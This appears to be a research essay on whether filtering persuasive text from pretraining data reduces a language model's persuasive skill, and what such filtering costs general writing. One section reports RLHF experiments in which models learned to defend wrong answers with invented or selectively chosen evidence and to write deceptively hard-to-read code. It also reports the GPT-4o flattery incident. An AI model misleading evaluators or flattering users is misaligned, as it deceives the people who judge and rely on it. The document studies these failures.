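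A filter can leave behind examples embedded in other text, as happened with French in GPT-2's training data. One English sentence there ended "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Persuasive text is embedded in other pages in much the same way. A news report about charity fraud may quote half of the fraudulent letter, and a novel may include a used-car salesman's pitch. The surrounding text even explains what the passage is for, just as the English sentence identifies the quoted words as French.

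How much these leftovers matter depends on how many examples the model needs to learn something. If a fact about a virus appears on 200 pages and a filter catches 95% of them, ten pages are left, and the model may never learn the fact. But if 50 million pages follow a statistic with the story of a named person, as the food bank's letter does with Ruth, an equally good filter leaves 2.5 million, which is surely enough for the model to learn the technique. Available classifiers for persuasion also catch far less than 95%.

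GPT-2 learned only basic French from the small amount that filtering left in its training data, and a model might likewise learn only basic persuasion from the persuasive text that filtering misses. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with single messages, the ability to write coherently for the assigned side seemed to account for most of the differences in persuasiveness between models, so a model with only basic skill may still be quite persuasive.

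### The best case for a filter

Some of what professional persuaders know isn't obvious to a good writer. A direct-mail fundraiser knows how to word a letter to someone who gave $50 three years ago and nothing since. A copywriter knows which kinds of subject line have done best in tests, and someone running an influence operation knows how to make 200 accounts look like 200 people. Much of this knowledge comes from trial and error. It appears mainly in trade blogs, course notes, leaked manuals and investigators' reports, and it has its own vocabulary, including terms like "lapsed donor" and "open rate".

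This specialized technique looks much more like medicine than persuasion in general does. A classifier could find text about it, other text wouldn't easily replace what was removed, and the model's ordinary prose would suffer little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities and gives the example of virology papers, which contribute disproportionately to a model's usefulness in harmful biology. A small number of marketing manuals may similarly supply much of a model's knowledge of campaigns. Such a filter might be the most sensible one for a developer worried about organized influence operations.

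A filter for ads and editorials would miss most of this text, however, which explains persuasion but isn't itself persuasive. Removing the text won't make a model much less persuasive, because models don't seem to have absorbed its practical lessons very well. GPT-4, for example, could barely tell popular company tweets from unpopular ones. Filtering out this text would probably do more to keep a model from planning a campaign than from writing a good letter.

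### Examples and manuals in the prompt

Suppose a filtered model does turn out to be less persuasive than a model trained after random removal of the same amount of text. The next thing to find out is how easily someone could close the gap. A simple measure is

recovery = 1 − (gap after the attempt) / (gap before the attempt)

where the gap is the difference in attitude change between the two models, and both models get the same help. If readers move 6 points after reading the control model's messages and 4.5 after reading the filtered model's, the gap is 1.5 points. If some form of help shrinks it to 0.3 points, the recovery is 80%. Confirming that a gap of 0.3 points still exists would take about 13,000 readers per group, even with a pre-test as good as Bai and colleagues' was, so an experiment of realistic size could show only that most of the gap had closed.

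The easiest way to help a filtered model regain a skill is to put a few examples in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tried this with 16 questions and answers about dangerous biology, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model. But those answers don't contain the facts needed for a new question, whereas 16 good fundraising letters show a model most of what it needs to write another. A persuasion filter would therefore probably withstand this attack much less well than the biology filter did. If it failed, it would offer little protection, since anyone can paste letters into a prompt.

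Another check is to put a manual, such as a few chapters on copywriting, in the model's prompt. In a similar test with biology abstracts, the filtered models easily used the information they were given. Only circuit breaking, a safeguard developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts, and it failed when researchers also fine-tuned the models.

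*Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance by arguing that a model adds little if an attacker can look up the dangerous text, because the attacker could have read it without the model's help. This argument is weaker for persuasion. A propagandist who has read a copywriting manual still has to write 10,000 messages, and much of a model's value is in doing that work for people.

In existing persuasion experiments, the closest thing to a manual is a prompt used by Wei and colleagues, who had models act as prosecutors before a simulated juror. The prompt defined 42 persuasion strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable, such as threats and invented evidence. Before any further training, it reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per case by 6% for the smaller of two models and 14% for the larger. So the models could use written definitions to change how they argued, but only slightly. A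 manual might do more for a model trained without editorials, since these models could already argue.

### Ordinary chat tuning

Developers turn nearly every base model into an assistant, so a filter's effect has to last through that training too. The effect of Rathi and Radford's medical filter did last, since their largest models wrote nonsense about bone cysts even after chat training. Ordinary chat data contains little medicine, so the models could relearn little of it.

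Safety that depends on behavior has been less durable. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, safety training brought every model's compliance with harmful requests close to zero. Fine-tuning on math problems then nearly quadrupled the rate for the model with standard pretraining. The rate rose much less for the models pretrained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The image generators in *No Safe Dose* produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on a collection of attractive images that all four classifiers had judged entirely safe. The researchers think this happened because the fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic.

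Something similar could easily happen with persuasion. Chat tuning teaches a model to stay on topic and do what the user asks, including arguing for the side the user picks. That alone could make a filtered model more persuasive, even if the chat data contained no advertisement or editorial. Researchers could test this by comparing the filtered and control models after light fine-tuning, then again after a full round of commercial-style chat training. If both models improved equally, the filter's effect would have lasted through chat training, but if the filtered model caught up, the filter would have removed something that any assistant learns anyway.

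### Training on human approval

After chat tuning, developers often train a model further to give answers that people approve of. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it uses a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer. A model can learn to persuade this way even if nobody intends to teach it, because one way to win approval for an answer is to convince people that it is right.

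Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Evaluators, who could read the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one that imitated judgments on this kind of task and one that imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They also trained another model to write programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check.

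In all three setups, evaluators approved the trained model's answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about stories, up from 41.0%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that passed simple checks and was harder to read.

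Serious flaws in this experiment weaken it as evidence that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't know the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't recognize the right answer either and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

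Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups with a newer model and the full stories. This time, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or test the other two setups. They don't dispute the general risk, and they note that training on feedback from users has misled people in real products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model trying too hard to please its users. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Flattery is a rather different failure from persuasion, though, because the model told the user what they already believed and didn't have to change their mind.

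So we can learn little from Wen and colleagues' results about approval training in which the judge can check the answer. They are better evidence about training in which the judge can't, which is the more relevant case for a persuasion filter. Unlike a question about a story, the question of whether the council should keep the branch library open has no correct answer, and few raters would check what the library costs per household. Training on their approval would reward the more convincing case almost by definition.

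Approval training is therefore probably the hardest of these checks for a filtered model to pass. Unlike the filtered text, it shows the model which arguments convinced people. It works only if the model sometimes writes good arguments that can be rewarded, but a model trained on lessons, essays and court rulings presumably will.

To test this, researchers could train a filtered model and its control on the same approval data, using raters and reward models with access to the relevant facts. They would then measure how much each model changes people's attitudes on political questions and, separately, how often it convinces people of wrong answers. The second measurement matters because a model can become more persuasive by being right more often, as Chandna and colleagues' version did, and few developers would want a filter to prevent that.

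## Measuring what removal costs general writing

A filter that passed all of these checks would still be of little use if a model trained on the filtered data wrote badly. No experiment has measured how removing persuasive text affects a model's general writing, but several have changed the mix of text in a corpus and tested the resulting models. One of these experiments trained some models only on advertising and others only on opinion.

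### Models trained on one register

Myntti and colleagues used the register labels in HPLT v2 to build a separate training set for each register. They trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on each set for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating text where a register had too little. They then tested the models on nine multiple-choice tests covering subjects such as school science, common sense and social situations. Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

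| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and description | 46.5 |
| Unfiltered web text | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Machine translations | 37.4 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

The advertising model beat only the models trained on machine translations and lyrics. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, all three did worse than guessing. Training on more advertising didn't help much either, raising the model's average by 5.7 points between 2 billion tokens and the end of training, compared with 10.3 for the opinion model.

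The opinion model ranked fourth among all the models, including the unfiltered baseline and the model trained on hybrid pages. Among models trained on a single register, only the one trained on descriptions clearly beat it. The opinion model was especially good at common sense, social situations and working out what a pronoun refers to.

Opinion also helped when mixed with other text. A mix of equal parts hybrid pages, instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%, and adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised this to 47.5%. Since every mix was limited to 100 billion tokens, the opinion text replaced some of the text that had done well by itself. The 0.9-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between the cleaned FineWeb corpus and the unfiltered text. However, the researchers trained only one model per mix, so part of the gain may be luck. They didn't try adding advertising to a mix or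 taking it out.

### Why removing a register is a different experiment

A developer considering a filter wants to know how a model changes when one register is missing and all the others are still there. Let v(C) be a model's score after training on corpus C. Training on register r alone measures

v(r)

while the cost of removing it is

v(everything) − v(everything except r)

and neither number determines the other. The lyrics model was the worst of all, but lyrics are such a small part of the web that a model trained without them would probably score about the same. Advertising could do badly alone and still contribute something in a mix. For example, a product page may be the only page that explains how a headlamp's battery works. Opinion could do well alone and still be easy to replace, if blogs and news reports teach the same things.

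In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured the second quantity for other kinds of text. They sorted the Pile's 22 text sources into nine groups. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole Pile and nine more, each with a different group left out, then fine-tuned all ten to answer questions.

Removing academic papers, 13% of the text, barely changed the average score and raised the score on academic questions by 2.2%. Removing the large group of ordinary web pages lowered the score on academic questions by 5.9%. The researchers suspect that the web pages and books already covered much of what was in the papers. The amount of text removed was a poor predictor of the drop in scores. Removing books, only 7% of the text, lowered the average score by 2.7%, while removing code and math, 19% of the text, lowered it by 0.1%.

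Advertising and opinion were scattered through the web pages, and neither was one of the nine groups. The experiment still shows why the advertising model's poor result isn't enough to determine what removing advertising would do.

### Mixes tuned for benchmarks

Wettig and colleagues came closer to testing removal when they looked for the mix of page formats that would do best on HellaSwag (the sentence-ending test) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They trained 512 tiny models on different random mixes and fitted a statistical model to predict benchmark performance from the mix. They then trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on the mix with the best predicted performance.

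| Format | Share of the crawl (%) | Share of the tuned mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Organizations' news | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 |

The tuned mix raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.4%. So a model can improve on these tests when trained without ads and reviews and with less than half as many product pages. But the improvement may come entirely from the tutorials and academic writing, whose shares grew about sixfold. Accuracy on the test of social situations, one of the nine, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%.

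The tuned mix also contains hardly any creative writing. Stories don't raise scores on multiple-choice exams, so a search that optimizes those scores will remove fiction along with spam, even if fiction is useful to a language model in other ways.

### Perplexity

The same experiments included a measure that doesn't depend on exams. Perplexity is another way of expressing L, the average loss per token:

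perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 12 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens.

Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity on pages from the ordinary crawl that they had kept out of training.

| Training text | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
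|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawl | 12.1 | 51.6 |
| Tuned mix of formats | 12.5 | 53.4 |
| DCLM filter | 14.0 | 55.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 14.7 | 54.2 |

The two quality filters, which also removed most advertising, raised models' exam scores but made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. With FineWeb-Edu, perplexity on that text rose from 12.1 to 14.7, an increase in loss of about 0.19 nats per token.

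To find out how much of this came from the changed mix of topics and formats, the researchers trained another model on randomly chosen pages, with each combination of topic and format as common as it was after FineWeb-Edu filtering. This model kept 84% of the gain in accuracy, but its perplexity was only 12.9. Most of the damage to prediction therefore came from the filter's choice of pages within each category. A persuasion filter that dropped some formats might likewise harm prediction less than one that scored every page, though it would miss more persuasive text.

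An overall perplexity can't show whether the damage matters, because it averages over all kinds of text. Suppose a filter removes ads and product pages, which make up 13.7% of tokens, and the model's loss on such pages rises by 1 while its loss on everything else stays the same. The overall loss rises by 0.137, and perplexity goes from 12.1 to

12.1 × e^0.137 ≈ 13.9

even though the model has become worse only at predicting advertising. A rise of 0.16 in the loss on everything except advertising would produce the same perplexity, and that would be a real cost.

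### Advertising looks cheaper to remove than opinion

Both sets of experiments suggest that a model can do without advertising more easily than without opinion. The model trained only on advertising learned little, and the tuned mix had a much smaller share of advertising. Training on opinion alone worked well, and adding opinion improved a mix that was already good. The tuned mix also kept about two thirds of the share of nonfiction writing, where WebOrganizer puts editorials, and most of the share of blogs.

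User reviews don't fit this pattern. They belong to the opinion register in one scheme, but they were dropped entirely from the tuned mix in the other. The benefit of opinion text may therefore come more from essays and blogs with extended reasoning than from reviews.

If persuasive skill comes mostly from sales copy, filtering out that copy could remove the skill with little harm to the model's general writing. If it comes from argument, which seems at least as likely given how well facts and evidence have persuaded people in political conversations, the filter would have to remove some of the more useful text on the web.

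All of this evidence comes from benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning, not writing. In a multiple-choice test, the model never has to write a paragraph. Myntti and colleagues point out that their tests would miss any poetic ability in the lyrics model. The tests would also miss a loss of style, tact or structure in a model trained without essays. The tests behind the reassuring results for biology filtering in *Deep Ignorance* have largely the same limitation.

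### A test of writing

To test writing, researchers would have to prompt the models to write and have people read the results. They should use the models from the experiment proposed earlier and mainly compare a filtered model with the control, whose training data had random pages removed.

The tasks should range from plainly persuasive to plainly neutral.

| Task | Is it persuasive? | How to read a loss |
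|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Yes, the applicant wants an interview | Largely what the filter is for |
| Grant proposal | Yes, the biologist wants $80,000 | Largely what the filter is for |
| Essay | Only if it argues for a position | Depends on the assignment |
| Health advice | Partly, when it urges the reader to see a doctor | Mostly a side effect |
| Dialogue in a story | Not toward the reader, though a character may be selling a car | A side effect |
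| Neutral summary | No | A side effect |

The filter is meant to cause some loss on the first two tasks. A developer who reduces a model's ability to change readers' minds can expect its cover letters to get worse too. Worse cover letters still hurt job applicants, so the developer would have to decide in advance how much loss to accept. A loss on neutral summaries would mean that the filter had damaged writing in general.

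Readers should answer more than one question about each pair of texts. For a cover letter, they could say which version is clearer, which sticks to the applicant's actual experience, and which applicant they would rather interview. If the filtered model lost only on the last question, the filter would have removed mainly persuasive skill. If its letters were also muddled, the filter would have harmed its general writing ability too.

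Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used a small version of this design in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They gave GPT-2 and several modified versions of it the first halves of 100 tweets and had each model write 30 more tokens per tweet. Three crowdworkers then compared each pair of continuations, one from the original model and one from a modified version, and chose the better one on topic, fluency and style.

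A test of a persuasion filter would need more. If two models write equally well, each should win about half of the comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to detect a difference of d from one half is roughly

n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d = 0.05, meaning that the control wins 55% of the time, n is 784. With d = 0.02, it is 4,900. Six tasks at d = 0.05 take about 4,700 comparisons, ideally with a new pair of texts for each, which is affordable compared with training the models. Readers shouldn't know which model wrote which text, the order should be random, and both texts should be about the same length so that readers don't reward the longer one. Someone with medical training should also check the health advice, because readers may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

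The second part of the test is cheaper. Researchers would measure the loss on unseen text from each register and calculate

change in loss on register r = L_filtered(r) − L_control(r)

With a good filter, the model's prediction scores would change a lot for advertising and hardly at all for recipes, court rulings or fiction. People should sort the test pages, because the classifier used for the filter would repeat its own mistakes and count the persuasive pages it had missed as ordinary text. The scores could reveal damage in registers that no writing task covers, but they can't replace the readers, since a model may predict a kind of text well and still write it badly.

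### What detoxification removed by accident

Developers have long tried to keep toxic language, such as slurs, threats and insults, out of models. The side effects show what else tests of a persuasion filter should measure. Xu and colleagues tested detoxified versions of GPT-2. One was fine-tuned on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select GPT-2's output.

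All the detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they also got worse at harmless text, more so for some groups than others. One technique raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English (the researchers' term for their comparison variety) and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of another technique, it was almost 400 times as high. The crowdworkers also found that, given the start of a tweet in African-American English, every detoxified model was more likely than the original to go off topic.

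Xu and colleagues blame the labeled data these techniques rely on. Annotators who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so classifiers learned to treat the dialect and the names of the groups as signs of abuse.

None of these techniques filtered pretraining data. But *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxification hurt the modeling of African-American English more than that of white-aligned English. The standard model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in white-aligned English (4.77). Text in the dialect makes up only about 0.07% of documents in C4, a widely used set of cleaned web text, so if a classifier wrongly removes some of those documents, a model has few others to learn from.

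Longpre and colleagues tested pretraining filters by removing pages from C4 that a toxicity classifier scored above various thresholds. A filter that kept 76% of the text lowered question-answering scores by 2.0% on average. The smaller amount of text can't fully explain the drop, because a quality filter that kept 73% raised scores by 1.2%. Pages that scored as highly toxic were longer and of higher measured quality than other pages, partly because books contain both good prose and strong language. A persuasion filter could easily remove good writing too, in the form of essays.

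Quality filters can also favor some writers over others. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found GPT-3's filter tended to favor text from wealthier zip codes, and that its judgments had little to do with factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

Later audits suggest these problems persist. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters meant to reduce harm and found that both word lists and classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so the bias depends on the filter.

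Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information, and next most often because it expressed a political viewpoint. All four filters also failed to flag an advertisement for cannabis gummies.

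A persuasion filter would target political viewpoints, among other things. Its mistakes would probably affect different people than a toxicity filter's would. Sermons count as opinion in the register scheme, so a filter for opinion would remove a good deal of religious writing. Some groups, such as tenants fighting an eviction or patients asking for research on a rare disease, may appear on the web largely through their campaigns. If a filter removed those pages, most of the remaining training text about these groups would be written by other people. To check for this, researchers could compare how often a filter flags text by or about different groups, and measure loss on dialects as well as registers.

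### Recognizing persuasion

People also use models to detect persuasion, such as when they check whether an email is a scam or an article is propaganda. A model trained on little persuasive text might be worse at this. The evidence is about toxic text, and researchers have tested models on both writing and recognizing it.

Longpre and colleagues found that their strictest filter, which kept 61% of C4, reduced the models' generation of toxic text by 52.1% and their accuracy at identifying it by 5.2%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from examples that people had written to fool classifiers. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest set, but by less than two points on two easier tests. Removing the 8% of pages that scored as least toxic improved identification by 1.4% and increased toxic generation by 15.6%.

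The filter reduced generation ten times as much as recognition, which looks like a good tradeoff. However, the researchers measured recognition after fine-tuning the models on thousands of labeled examples, which may have restored some of the ability the filter removed. The filter might reduce recognition more in models that judge text without this training.

Li and colleagues compared models trained on a fixed amount of clean text, with and without added 4chan posts. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. The classifiers did about one percentage point better on average on the model trained with 4chan text, and a few parts of that model became particularly good at telling them apart. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens most closely associated with each model's internal direction for toxicity. About 11 of these were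 toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with 6 in the model trained without it.

The same could happen with persuasion, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A filter would leave in news reports about scams, histories of propaganda and advice on spotting dishonest advertisements, all of which explain what to look for. Models trained on unfiltered text also have less skill to lose, because they aren't very good at recognizing propaganda. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.66 on ProBel's news items. However, subtle persuasion can't be identified from a single word, as much toxic language can. If filtering weakens recognition most on difficult examples, as it did with toxicity, the loss would be greatest where readers most need help.

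Researchers could test this by giving the filtered and control models the same scam emails, news articles and honest appeals, first with only a short instruction and then after fine-tuning on labeled examples. If the filtered model matched the control after fine-tuning, a developer could use fine-tuning to restore recognition, but the examples would put some persuasive text back into the model's training.

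Another option is to label such text and leave it in the corpus. A method that Li and colleagues used for comparison attaches a toxicity score to each piece of training text and starts every prompt with a score of zero. This lowered a model's toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on another. A developer could label advertisements and editorials the same way, and the model would still learn from them. Labeling might reduce unrequested sales pitches and help the model recognize persuasion, but it wouldn't remove its persuasive skill, since anyone who controlled the prompt could ask for text with the opposite label.
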